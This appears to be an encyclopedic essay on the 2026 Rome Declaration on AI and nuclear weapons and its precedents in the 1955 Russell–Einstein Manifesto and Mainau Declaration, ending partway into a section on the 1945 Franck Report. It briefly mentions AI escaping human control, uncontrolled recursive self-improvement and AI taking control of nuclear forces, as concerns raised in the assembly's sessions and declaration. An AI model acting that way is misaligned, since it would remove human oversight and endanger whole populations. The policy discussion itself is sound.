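# The 2026 Rome Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons and the Tradition of Nobel Laureate Appeals Against Nuclear War

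## The July 2026 assembly and what its declaration says

The Rome Declaration is a public appeal about artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons. More than 200 people adopted it in July 2026 at a meeting in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, and Nobel laureates who took part signed it in Rome's city hall on 16 July. The declaration calls on the nuclear-armed states to negotiate the elimination of their weapons. It also calls for a treaty on the use of AI in the systems that control those weapons, and for a joint slowdown in the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

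Nobel laureates have signed appeals against nuclear war since 1955. In July of that year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed, and eighteen laureates issued the first Mainau Declaration from an island in Lake Constance. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), the yearly gathering that produces the Mainau declarations, 104 laureates renewed that warning in 2024. In July 2025, about 20 laureates and some 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, 2025). Much of what the Rome signatories ask of nuclear states has a precedent in these texts, but the Rome declaration devotes more of its text to AI than they do.

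### Castel Gandolfo and the Capitoline Hill

The Vatican hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, but accounts differ on who organised it. In *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' federation that won the peace prize in 1985, credits itself and the group behind the Chicago assembly. Taboada and Torres Fonseca's *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (2026) names the main organiser as the Domus Communis Foundation, a church foundation chaired by Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi. *Prof. Winright to participate in Global Summit* (2026), a notice from St Patrick's Pontifical University, Maynooth, published before the event, lists a dozen supporting institutions, with Domus Communis as general secretariat, which fits both accounts.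 The supporters include Pugwash (the scientists' conferences that grew out of the 1955 manifesto), the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The disarmament groups probably supplied the idea and many of the guests, while Domus Communis ran the event.

The first two days, 14 and 15 July, took place at Borgo Laudato si', a Vatican site within the gardens. De Carvalho's *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (2026) reports that on the opening morning a cardinal outlined *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV had published in May. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia and peace laureate, spoke after him, as did the physicist David Gross and Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International. Later sessions covered subjects such as AI escaping human control, and speakers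 included researchers from the Anthropic Institute and DeepMind.

The participants also split into closed working groups. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, sat in one on "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", which covered AI regulation, international law and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* records that speakers repeatedly asked how to define meaningful human control. The groups had existing material to work from. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes a sentence about "an equally dangerous AI race" from the organisers' preparatory material, and the adopted preamble repeats it word for word.

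On 16 July the participants moved to the Giulio Cesare chamber of the city hall on the Capitoline Hill. Mayor Roberto Gualtieri opened the session, and later speakers included the Chicago astrophysicist Daniel Holz; Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for Rome; and the journalist and peace laureate Maria Ressa. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports that Gross, who had come to sign the declaration, told the chamber that its suggestions were simple ones everybody had heard before. His description is fair for the nuclear suggestions but much less so for the others.

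Leo XIV seems to have stayed away from the public sessions. On 1 July the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings had announced discussions with him on AI and nuclear weapons, and he was nearby at Castel Gandolfo until 27 July, according to Angelus News' *Vatican hosts 200+ Nobel laureates, scholars for global AI security summit* (2026). But neither de Carvalho's first-day report for Vatican News nor the Vatican Media report of the signing that ICN carried mentions a papal speech or audience. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, names five cardinals who addressed the conference but does not list Leo among the speakers. Vatican reporters would hardly have left out a speech by the pope, so he almost certainly gave none in open session. A private meeting remains possible, though nobody quoted in these reports mentions one.

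The July assembly is easy to confuse with a later papal audience. On 2 December 2026, the pope spoke to Nobel laureates about AI and peace, but they were guests of the twentieth World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, a separate series. His speech, *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace* (Leo XIV, 2026), did not mention the July assembly. Taboada and Torres Fonseca had already mistakenly given the July meeting the summit's name.

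### Participants and signatories

Mares reports "more than two dozen" laureates, while Taboada and Torres Fonseca report more than 30. Most of the difference arises because the organisers counted organisations as well as people. The notice from St Patrick's Pontifical University, Maynooth gives a total of 30 "Nobel Laureates and Nobel-laureate organizations", which includes bodies such as IPPNW and Pugwash. Somewhat fewer than 30 individual laureates therefore probably attended, or about one participant in seven.

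The laureates came from peace, medicine, economics and physics, according to Clarke. Nearly all those whom reporters name are from peace (Santos, Ressa, Muhammad Yunus, Denis Mukwege, Jody Williams) or physics (Gross, Brian Schmidt, Arthur McDonald). Nuclear researchers from more than 30 institutions, former heads of state, and religious leaders of several faiths also attended. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) also lists 20 "top AI leaders" from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Aaru. Mares mentions a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, whose presence disarmament advocates welcomed, and the actress Sharon Stone, who attended as an honorary peace ambassador.

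Far fewer people signed the declaration than adopted it. Its heading attributes the adoption to "the participants", meaning the whole assembly. ANU reports that the laureates in attendance signed it on 16 July, and Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, puts their number at "over a dozen". Staff of the AI companies took part in the meeting, which endorsed a slowdown of their own industry, but none of these accounts lists a company among the signatories, and employees' attendance does not commit their employers. The organisers have since opened the list to the public, according to the page description of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*.

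The declaration is known by two titles because the organisers announced one before the meeting and the assembly adopted another. The announced title was "Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace", followed by references to nuclear and autonomous weapons, new digital protocols and models of digital development. The adopted document is titled "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons", and keeps the pope's phrase about peace only in its subtitle. Several news agencies kept the announced title, and ANU uses both for the same document. The announced title is misleading about autonomous weapons. According to Global Issues' *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026), Callamard warned the assembly about them, but the adopted text addresses them only in connection with nuclear launch.

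### Arsenals, deterrence and the two treaties

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Two weeks before the Rome ceremony, Gross told the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War and that arms control had since cut the number by a factor of seven. That leaves about 10,000, though the count is higher if it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. James Muller, a co-founder of IPPNW, says the United States and Russia hold 90% of the total.

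No treaty has limited those two arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026, the date that Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* had given in advance. Gross estimates the yearly probability of nuclear war at about two percent, twice his figure for the end of the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 34 years is 0.98^34, or roughly one half, so he speaks of a "half-life" of civilisation. The two percent is a physicist's judgement, and there is no series of past nuclear wars to check it against.

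The nine governments justify their weapons mainly by nuclear deterrence, which means preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Strategists call it mutually assured destruction when two adversaries can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The threat of retaliation depends on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a launch. Some states also adopt launch on warning, a readiness to fire when sensors report incoming missiles and before any warhead has landed. This lets them use their land-based missiles before an enemy can destroy them, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war.

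Two treaties are relevant to the declaration. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Of the four other nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans the weapons for its members, but no nuclear-armed state is a member. The Holy See is a member, and IPPNW gives the church's support for abolition as one reason the assembly met at the Vatican.

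### The preamble

In the preamble to *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly write that the world had a chance to avoid a permanent state of fear when nuclear weapons were new, but "failed". They see "a similar danger" in AI and list the ways it could bring war closer.

Only the first of these concerns AI inside nuclear systems, where it can leave little time for human judgement in a crisis or replace that judgement. The others bear on nuclear weapons indirectly. Mass job loss sharpens economic rivalry between nuclear-armed states, AI-assisted cyberattacks damage civilian and strategic infrastructure, and information warfare destroys the shared facts that rivals need to trust each other. The participants add that without trust there can be no verification, which means using methods that rivals accept to check that an agreement is being kept.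 A further passage, on the concentration of computing power and data in a few countries and corporations, is about AI alone. The declaration offers no support for these claims, including its forecasts, as one would expect in a text of a few pages meant for the public.

The preamble ends by addressing deterrence. The participants reject the belief that lasting security can rest on fear or domination, and they write that "Security cannot rest indefinitely upon the reality of mutual destruction". Because of the word "indefinitely", a reader who thinks deterrence is tolerable until something better replaces it could agree with that sentence.

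### The six principles

The principles are 24 sentences long. Nine sentences are about AI alone (one with a passing comparison to nuclear weapons), five are about nuclear weapons alone, and only four are about the use of AI in or against nuclear forces. The other six mention both technologies side by side or refer to global threats in general.

| Principle | Nuclear weapons alone | AI alone | AI in or against nuclear forces | Both side by side, or threats in general | Addressed to |
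|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disarming the Next Arms Race | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Governments, frontier AI developers, researchers, the international community |
| 2. Responsible Development | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | AI developers, other organisations, governments |
| 3. Responsible Use | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Nuclear states, for one demand; otherwise nobody by name |
| 4. Responsible Governance | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Governments, corporations, international organisations |
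| 5. Responsible Leadership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Nobody by name |
| 6. Nuclear Disarmament | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nuclear-armed states, the international community |

The press coverage could have given readers a different impression. The headline of IPPNW's release referred to the abolition of nuclear weapons and "noting" the risks of AI, and the release quoted only one passage from the declaration, taken from the sixth principle.

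In the first principle, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly treats AI as an arena of strategic competition. It asks for mechanisms to share AI's benefits, applications that serve human wellbeing, and restraint in the "most destabilizing applications", which it does not specify. The closing sentence is a demand to disarm "the next arms race, both AI and nuclear".

Under the second principle, AI companies should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and be liable if the models depart from them. The assembly then says that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The ban applies only if the process is "fully-automated" and "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" the systems. A company that keeps a few people in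 the process, or is confident it can halt its systems, could argue that it already complies.

Under the third principle, the first to address nuclear weapons and AI together, an automated system must never make the final decision to launch. A new international treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch, so as to preserve meaningful human control. Mares describes this as a call for a treaty "banning artificial intelligence from nuclear launch systems", which is stronger than what the assembly adopted. Prohibiting only reckless integration implies that some integration is acceptable, but the participants give no test for telling the two apart. They also don't define meaningful human control, the term that had occupied them for two days. The declaration omits a more precise rule, that at least two humans must take part in any decision on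 nuclear use. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the chemistry laureate W. E. Moerner had presented this rule at Lindau two weeks earlier as a core position of the Chicago group.

The word "final" leaves another gap, since a machine could detect the attack, assess it and recommend the response before a person gives the order. Callamard made much the same point about conventional strikes when she said, according to Global Issues, that dependence on automated systems "profoundly changes" how armies prepare and conduct operations even when a human officially keeps the last word. The assembly does ask nuclear states for fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks whether an intruder or an AI system could take control of its forces or manipulate them. This is the only demand in the principle that a single state could meet without waiting for others.

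The fourth principle again leaves out nuclear weapons, although it contains the furthest-reaching request the participants make of the AI industry. Governments, corporations and international organisations should "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and evaluations, meaning tests of a model by its developer and by outsiders. Read strictly, the cautious verb "enable" means that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants the mechanisms that would make a slowdown possible. It specifies neither a speed nor a threshold at which developers should slow down. The Assembly also supports the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and asks for more research on international institutions.

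The fifth principle is the loosest. It covers educating and involving young people, who will inherit nuclear weapons, AI and "other potentially catastrophic threats". It also covers a digital commons of data about such threats, but does not specify who should build it.

The declaration ends with nuclear disarmament, its longest topic. The participants want negotiations, within a time-bound framework, that lead to the "verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons", though they set no date. They also want states to strengthen the norms of both the NPT and the TPNW. They seek to eliminate only nuclear weapons and would let AI continue under conditions. Until nuclear weapons are eliminated, they want lower alert levels, longer decision times, a move away from launch on warning, and better crisis communications. None of these sentences mentions AI, although longer decision times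 would ease the first worry listed in the preamble, whether the haste comes from software or from a missile's flight time. They also don't name any country, whereas at Lindau Moerner had summarised the Chicago recommendations as a request to Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START and to bring China into future talks.

The last sentence of this principle exists in two versions. In the copy that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* hosts, nuclear nations should reduce the role of their weapons, "strengthen strategic stability" and make first use less likely. The copy of *Humanity at the Threshold* on the website of The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, omits the words about stability. This copy is probably the later one, because it spells the encyclical's title correctly and the other does not. Clarke quotes its wording. Strategic stability,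 a term from deterrence theory, means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis. The phrase fits poorly with the declaration's preamble, which rejects security through mutual destruction. An editor may have cut it for that reason, or just to shorten the sentence.

In the second-to-last sentence of both copies, the assembly quotes "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", which it credits to "Nobel Laureates Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein", who were writing about the hydrogen bomb in 1955. The final sentence, in the assembly's own words, warns that the survival of people now living and of future generations is at stake.

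## The two appeals of July 1955

Near the end of their declaration, the Rome signatories quote the words "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Bertrand Russell first spoke them on BBC radio on 23 December 1954, in a talk about the hydrogen bomb. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he made public on 9 July 1955, is largely a shortened version of that talk. In both he asked governments to give up war, as did the eighteen laureates who issued the first Mainau Declaration on 15 July. The Rome signatories ask governments to give up a weapon. Russell thought that was worth doing, but he did not think it would be a safeguard once a war had begun.

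### From Bikini to the broadcast

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima and more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout drifted onto a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone the Americans had marked as dangerous. The 23 men on board fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

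Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, met Russell in April, when both appeared on a BBC television programme about the test. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), Rotblat recalls that he later analysed the fallout and deduced that the bomb had worked in three stages: fission, fusion and then fission again. The last stage produced most of the radioactivity, and the American authorities were trying to conceal it. Rotblat told Russell, who became more and more agitated about what a war with such bombs would do.

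According to the editor's introduction in McMaster University's *Man's Peril* (2019), Russell offered the BBC a radio talk in July 1954, and a producer accepted it for the end of the year. In November another producer proposed making it one of three talks by people of different generations, including the runner Roger Bannister. Russell answered that he had planned "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind" and that the BBC could surely find some other old man. The BBC gave way, and between six and seven million people heard his talk straight after the nine o'clock news. The Spectator's reviewer, in *Television and Radio* (1954), found it "infinitely more disturbing than 1984".

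Russell's practical proposal that evening was for neutral governments to appoint experts who would report on what a hydrogen-bomb war would do to belligerents and neutrals alike, and then to ask the great powers whether they accepted the findings. He compared the two blocs to duellists. Each might want to call off the duel, but neither could say so without looking like a coward, so only friends of both could suggest a settlement. He tried to interest India and met its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in February 1955. Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, thinks that Russell considered this plan more promising than his other scheme, a statement by scientists, until the Indian government backed away in late March.

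### Signatures from both blocs

The idea of a statement came partly from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French laureate in chemistry, a Communist and the president of the pro-Soviet World Peace Council. He wrote to Russell on 31 January 1955 (Blitz, 2000, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*). Joliot-Curie wanted an international conference to prepare the text. Russell preferred "a declaration by a small number of eminent men", probably, in Bone's view, because few Western scientists would have come to a conference called by Joliot-Curie's organisations. Russell wrote to Einstein on 11 February, and Einstein replied that he agreed "with every word" (History News Network, *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*).

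Einstein and Russell both wanted signatories from each side of the Cold War. Einstein thought that people as political as Joliot-Curie could sign if others from the opposite camp balanced them. Russell had spent the late 1940s urging the West to put pressure on the Soviet Union, and had even considered a preventive war, so nobody could easily take him for a Communist sympathiser. He worried that the West would see the appeal as a Communist project, or that the East would see it as an anti-Communist one, and that governments on that side would then have an excuse to ignore it.

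In April Russell went over the draft with Eric Burhop, a London physicist and Joliot-Curie's main contact in Britain. A call for a conference of scientists, placed at the top, replaced the commission of neutral experts. Russell then sent out the draft with a list of the people he hoped would sign. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* lists fifteen people besides Einstein and Russell, of whom only five signed: Max Born, Leopold Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa.

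Some of the refusals confirmed his worry. The American chemist Harold Urey wrote that he did not mind Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones. Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, complained that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had discovered nuclear fission, objected to the number of Communists and Easterners on the list and thought his signature would damage an appeal he was planning with Born. Russell also failed to get the signatures of the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn, the Chinese geologist Li Szu-kuang and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha. Infeld, who lived in Poland, was the only signatory from a Communist country.

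In a letter dated 11 April, Einstein agreed to sign. A week later Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced that Einstein had died. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* quotes Russell's recollection that he saw his plan "falling through". He found Einstein's letter at his hotel in Paris.

Einstein's death brought the appeal a great deal of publicity and also fixed its wording. Russell could not change the substance without removing Einstein's signature, and other scientists had begun to reply to the same draft. Joliot-Curie accepted this when he met Russell in Paris that April, but he kept pressing for changes until the night before publication, when his representative reached Russell shortly before midnight. They settled on footnotes, which Russell had already used to satisfy the American geneticist Hermann Muller.

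Muller, the physicist Percy Bridgman, the chemist Linus Pauling and Rotblat completed the list of eleven. Nine of the eleven were Nobel laureates at the time, and Rotblat received the peace prize forty years later. Russell at first left Born's name off. According to Bone, Born had grumbled in a letter about signing beside Joliot-Curie and Powell, whom he called known Communists, and Russell seems to have read the letter as a refusal. This is a better explanation than Blitz's, which puts the omission down to haste.

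Russell presented the manifesto to a packed press conference at Caxton Hall in Westminster. He asked Rotblat to chair it because he expected technical questions about the bomb. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, place the event at the Guildhall, but Rotblat, who was there, names Caxton Hall, as does the typed transcript that Blitz cites.

Kraft and Sachse make a more consequential mistake when they write that the signatories called for an end to nuclear tests. The manifesto contains no such demand. It mentions testing only to cite Bikini as evidence of how far fallout can spread, and Bone describes Russell in these years as reluctant to press for a halt to testing.

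### The argument, step by step

The full text, with its footnotes, is in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). Russell wrote for a general audience and scattered his argument over several paragraphs and a closing resolution. In order, it runs:

1. In any future world war, governments will use nuclear weapons.
2. A war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.
3. Agreements made in peacetime not to use the bombs will not hold in war.
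4. Governments must therefore settle all their disputes by peaceful means.

The claim about broken agreements is there to block an obvious reply, that states could ban the bombs and keep their wars.

**Nuclear weapons in a future world war.** The signatories write that governments will "certainly" use them. There has been no world war since to test this prediction directly, but Russell and Einstein had already done poorly with a similar one. In 1930 both signed an appeal, which Blitz quotes, warning that a new war would mean the "annihilation of a large part of the population" by fire, gas and chemicals. The war that began in 1939 killed tens of millions of people, but Britain and Germany never used their large stocks of poison gas against each other. Germany held back even when it was collapsing, which shows that a government fighting for survival can leave a terrible weapon unused, at least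 when its enemy has it too.

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan without using one, and India and Pakistan did not use theirs when they fought each other in 1999 and 2025. These cases count against the view that a nuclear state will use its bombs whenever it is losing. They are weaker evidence about a world war, because in none of them did a nuclear-armed state face destruction. The word "certainly" was too strong in 1955 and still is, but a substantial probability of nuclear use would support Russell's argument nearly as well, given the consequences he expected.

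Russell wrote more cautiously about the end of the human race in the July manifesto than he had spoken about it on the radio the previous December. In the broadcast, he described a bomb 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and a war "quite likely to put an end to the human race". The manifesto reduced the figure to 2,500 and said that a war "might quite possibly" do so. The broadcast ended by offering a new paradise and warning that otherwise "nothing lies before you but universal death", according to McMaster University's exhibition page *Man's Peril*. The manifesto warned only of "the risk of universal death". Russell may have softened these passages because he needed physicists to sign the manifesto. The lower figure was realistic, since it implies a bomb of about 38 megatons and the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 in 1961. Nobody has built a bomb close to the 375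 megatons that the earlier figure implies.

Russell's evidence for extinction was weak. In the talk he had quoted two air marshals and a physiologist. His notes also contained a forecast by the nuclear physicist Otto Frisch, which he did not use. Frisch had said only that fallout from many hydrogen bombs might make the atmosphere "harmful to living organisms".

Later research supports Frisch's caution. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is roughly a thousandth of what it was after one hour. People in shelters, or far from the targets, could outlive it. In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the human species would survive a 10,000-megaton war.

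Since Russell wrote, researchers have found a more dangerous mechanism. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known since 1983 as nuclear winter. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Other modellers expect far less soot to reach the stratosphere. Even if five billion people died, a few billion would survive, so extinction looks unlikely, though nobody can model how the loss of trade, medicine and government would affect them.

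The argument does not depend on human extinction. In a passage Bone quotes, Russell wrote that war "has ceased to be able to achieve its ends". He saw this as the new development, and did not think the hydrogen bomb more wicked than earlier weapons. A war that killed most of the people on both sides would prove him right even if humanity eventually recovered.

Russell argued that if the great powers agreed to ban hydrogen bombs and then went to war, both would start building them at once, because a side that built them alone would "inevitably be victorious". In an earlier paragraph, the signatories deny that any steps can still bring military victory. The two statements are compatible if victory is impossible when both sides have the bomb but assured when only one does.

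The history of poison gas partly supports him. Britain and Germany had both accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use, but each also knew that the other could retaliate. Japan used gas in China, which could not respond with gas of its own. The promise seems to have held where the other side could retaliate, and a world that had destroyed its nuclear bombs would have none ready for retaliation.

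Inspection is the best answer to this. Inspectors could make sure that states gave up their plutonium and highly enriched uranium along with the bombs, so rebuilding would take much longer. South Africa dismantled six bombs around 1990 and later let inspectors check its account. Russell had called inspection essential in the 1940s. But inspectors cannot remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and industrial states fighting a long war would have time to use it.

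**From world war to all war.** The last step of the argument is the weakest. In the resolution, the signatories ask governments to admit that "a world war" cannot further their purposes and "consequently" to settle all disputes peacefully. A government could accept this about world war and still fight a small war. To rule that out, the argument needs the premise that small wars may grow into large ones, which the Mainau signatories stated in their text but Russell did not. Readers tend to supply it for him. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, for instance, gives the reasoning as "Any war could lead to nuclear annihilation."

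It is also unclear why governments that would break a promise not to use a weapon once at war would keep a promise not to go to war, which they had already made in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and the UN Charter of 1945. One possible reply is that the temptations to break these promises arise at different times. A government that breaks its promise not to fight has to choose catastrophe while it is still at peace, whereas one that builds bombs during a war is already fighting and is trying to avoid defeat. This makes the promise not to fight somewhat easier to keep, but it hardly guarantees that governments will keep it.

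Blitz shows that neither Russell nor Einstein was a strict pacifist. Russell held that very few wars are worth fighting, and Einstein, in a 1953 letter, allowed force against an enemy who destroys life for its own sake. Both wanted a world authority strong enough to keep the peace, and Russell wanted it to have a monopoly of the major weapons. On this point the manifesto says only that abolishing war "will demand distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", so people who disagreed about what those limitations should be could still sign it.

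### Abolishing the weapons as a first step

One paragraph of the manifesto deals with an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of armaments. The signatories did not consider this "an ultimate solution", but they thought it would be useful in two ways. Any agreement between East and West would reduce tension. And if each side believed that the other had destroyed its thermonuclear weapons, both would be less afraid of a sudden attack like Pearl Harbor. The signatories would therefore welcome such an agreement, "though only as a first step".

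The radio talk has no such paragraph. Russell added the paragraph by hand to the first draft of the manifesto, and he admitted to Muller that he did so "to conciliate Communist opinion". A ban on nuclear weapons was the Soviet Union's main proposal at the time and the favourite cause of the World Peace Council. A ban would also have helped the Soviet side, which had the larger armies, and Western governments insisted on inspection first. Russell had refused to support the ban when a Communist-aligned committee in Britain asked him to. He told its secretary that scrapping the existing bombs and signing a ban would not keep such weapons out of another world war, and that only "the avoidance of war" was of any use.

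The three footnotes follow the same political lines. Muller wanted the "general reduction of armaments" to mean "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments". "Balanced" was the term used by the Western powers, which wanted cuts that would offset the Soviet lead in manpower. The Soviet Union proposed that each great power cut its forces by about a third, which would have preserved that lead. By adding the note, Muller avoided endorsing a nuclear ban that left the Soviet army in place.

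In one note, Joliot-Curie qualified the question whether mankind shall "renounce war" by adding "as a means of settling differences between States". This leaves out civil wars and revolutions, and probably also colonial uprisings like the one that had begun in French Algeria eight months earlier, though he gave no reasons for the addition. In his other note, he specified that all states must agree to the limits on sovereignty and that the limits must be in the interests of all. Pro-Soviet groups regarded world government as an American scheme and had called Russell a stooge of American imperialism for supporting it, so Joliot-Curie, as a Communist, had good reason to insist on consent.

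These reservations suggest how far the eleven signatories agreed. All of them accepted that a world war would be a disaster for everyone, but they did not agree on what renouncing war covered or which weapons should be given up first.

### The Mainau Declaration of 15 July

Hahn and Born had been working on their own text since the spring. They presented it on Mainau on the last day of the fifth Lindau meeting. It had 18 signatures at first and 52 within a year. Born, Muller and Yukawa signed both appeals.

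Hahn and Born deliberately chose scientists with Western sympathies. Born told Russell that the advice came from Infeld, the only man from a Communist country on Russell's list. Infeld had told Born in Berlin that an initiative by Western scholars, without known Communists, would be of the greatest importance. He presumably saw that Western governments would find it harder to dismiss. Born hoped to merge the two projects eventually. Russell praised the Mainau text in a letter to *The Sunday Times* but regretted that no Communist had signed, and he repeated the complaint when he added his own name the following January. Blitz judges that the declaration had less impact than the manifesto because it lacked both Einstein and the Communists.

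The Mainau Declaration is much shorter than the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and in some respects better argued. The laureates write that the total use of existing weapons could contaminate the earth so badly that "whole peoples can be annihilated", including neutral ones. This claim is more modest than the manifesto's warning that nuclear war might end the human race, and it has held up better.

They also explain what Russell did not, which is why someone who fears a nuclear war should object to a small conventional one. They ask who could guarantee that a war between great powers would not become a deadly one. They call it a delusion to think that small conflicts can always be decided with traditional weapons, since a nation in extreme danger will not deny itself any weapon that technology can produce. So far the prediction about small conflicts has been wrong, as Vietnam and Afghanistan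 show, but the laureates wrote "always", so a single exception would prove them right. They also doubt that fear of the weapons can prevent war in the long run.

The laureates end by demanding that all nations decide to "renounce force as a final resort", and warn that nations will otherwise cease to exist. The fuller wording that History News Network quotes adds "of policy" after "final resort", so the laureates are asking governments to rule out war even when diplomacy fails. They do not suggest abolishing nuclear weapons, which Russell suggested as a first step. They name no treaty or institution, and do not say how a state that renounces force should deal with one that does not.

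### Giving up war and giving up a weapon

Seventy-one years later the participants in the Rome assembly quoted Russell and reversed his priorities.

| | Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Mainau Declaration, 1955 | Rome Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand on nuclear weapons and war | Settle all disputes without war | Renounce force as a final resort of policy | Eliminate nuclear weapons |
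| Place of abolishing the weapons | A first step | Not mentioned | The goal, through negotiations within a time-bound framework |
| Abolition of war | The goal | The goal | Not mentioned |
| Limits on national sovereignty | Necessary, though "distasteful" | Not mentioned | No general limit on sovereignty |

Either aim, abolishing war or abolishing nuclear weapons, could be achieved without the other. Russell's world authority would have abolished war but kept the most powerful weapons for itself. The Rome Declaration's demands, if met, would eliminate nuclear weapons but leave states able to fight each other with other weapons.

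There are good reasons for the narrower demand. Governments have already renounced aggressive war on paper, so another appeal to do so would give them nothing new to agree to. Weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, and states have already negotiated bans on biological and chemical ones. Abolishing nuclear weapons would also remove some dangers that don't depend on a decision to start a war, such as a nuclear launch triggered by a false alarm. Russell recognized part of this when he wrote that abolition would lessen the fear of surprise attack.

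Russell's objection still applies, though. The Rome Declaration calls for elimination that is "verifiable and irreversible". Russell would have accepted verification as a condition but denied that elimination could be irreversible. The economist and Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling made a similar argument in 2009. In a world without nuclear weapons, he wrote, a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, and any serious crisis could set off a race in which the first to finish would be tempted to strike. That danger depends on how long rebuilding takes. If inspections could lengthen it from weeks to years, leaders would have time to end a war before it turned nuclear, and elimination would be much more valuable than Russell thought. The Rome Declaration does not discuss what should happen if a major war breaks out after all nuclear weapons have been eliminated.

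## Other kinds of appeal by scientists, 1945 to 2025

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first Mainau Declaration are collective appeals, short public texts in which several prominent people jointly ask governments or the public to act. Scientists have also tried to influence nuclear policy by writing secret reports, collecting thousands of signatures, refusing to do certain work and speaking through institutions, such as the pope's scientific academy in 1981 and 1982. The Rome Declaration shares some features with several of these efforts, but it most closely resembles the laureates' declarations of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 declaration, from Chicago, lists specific nuclear measures, many of which the Rome signatories left out.

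### Secret advice in 1945

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the wartime bomb project, finished a secret report for a committee that the US Secretary of War had set up. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. It recommended that the government first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

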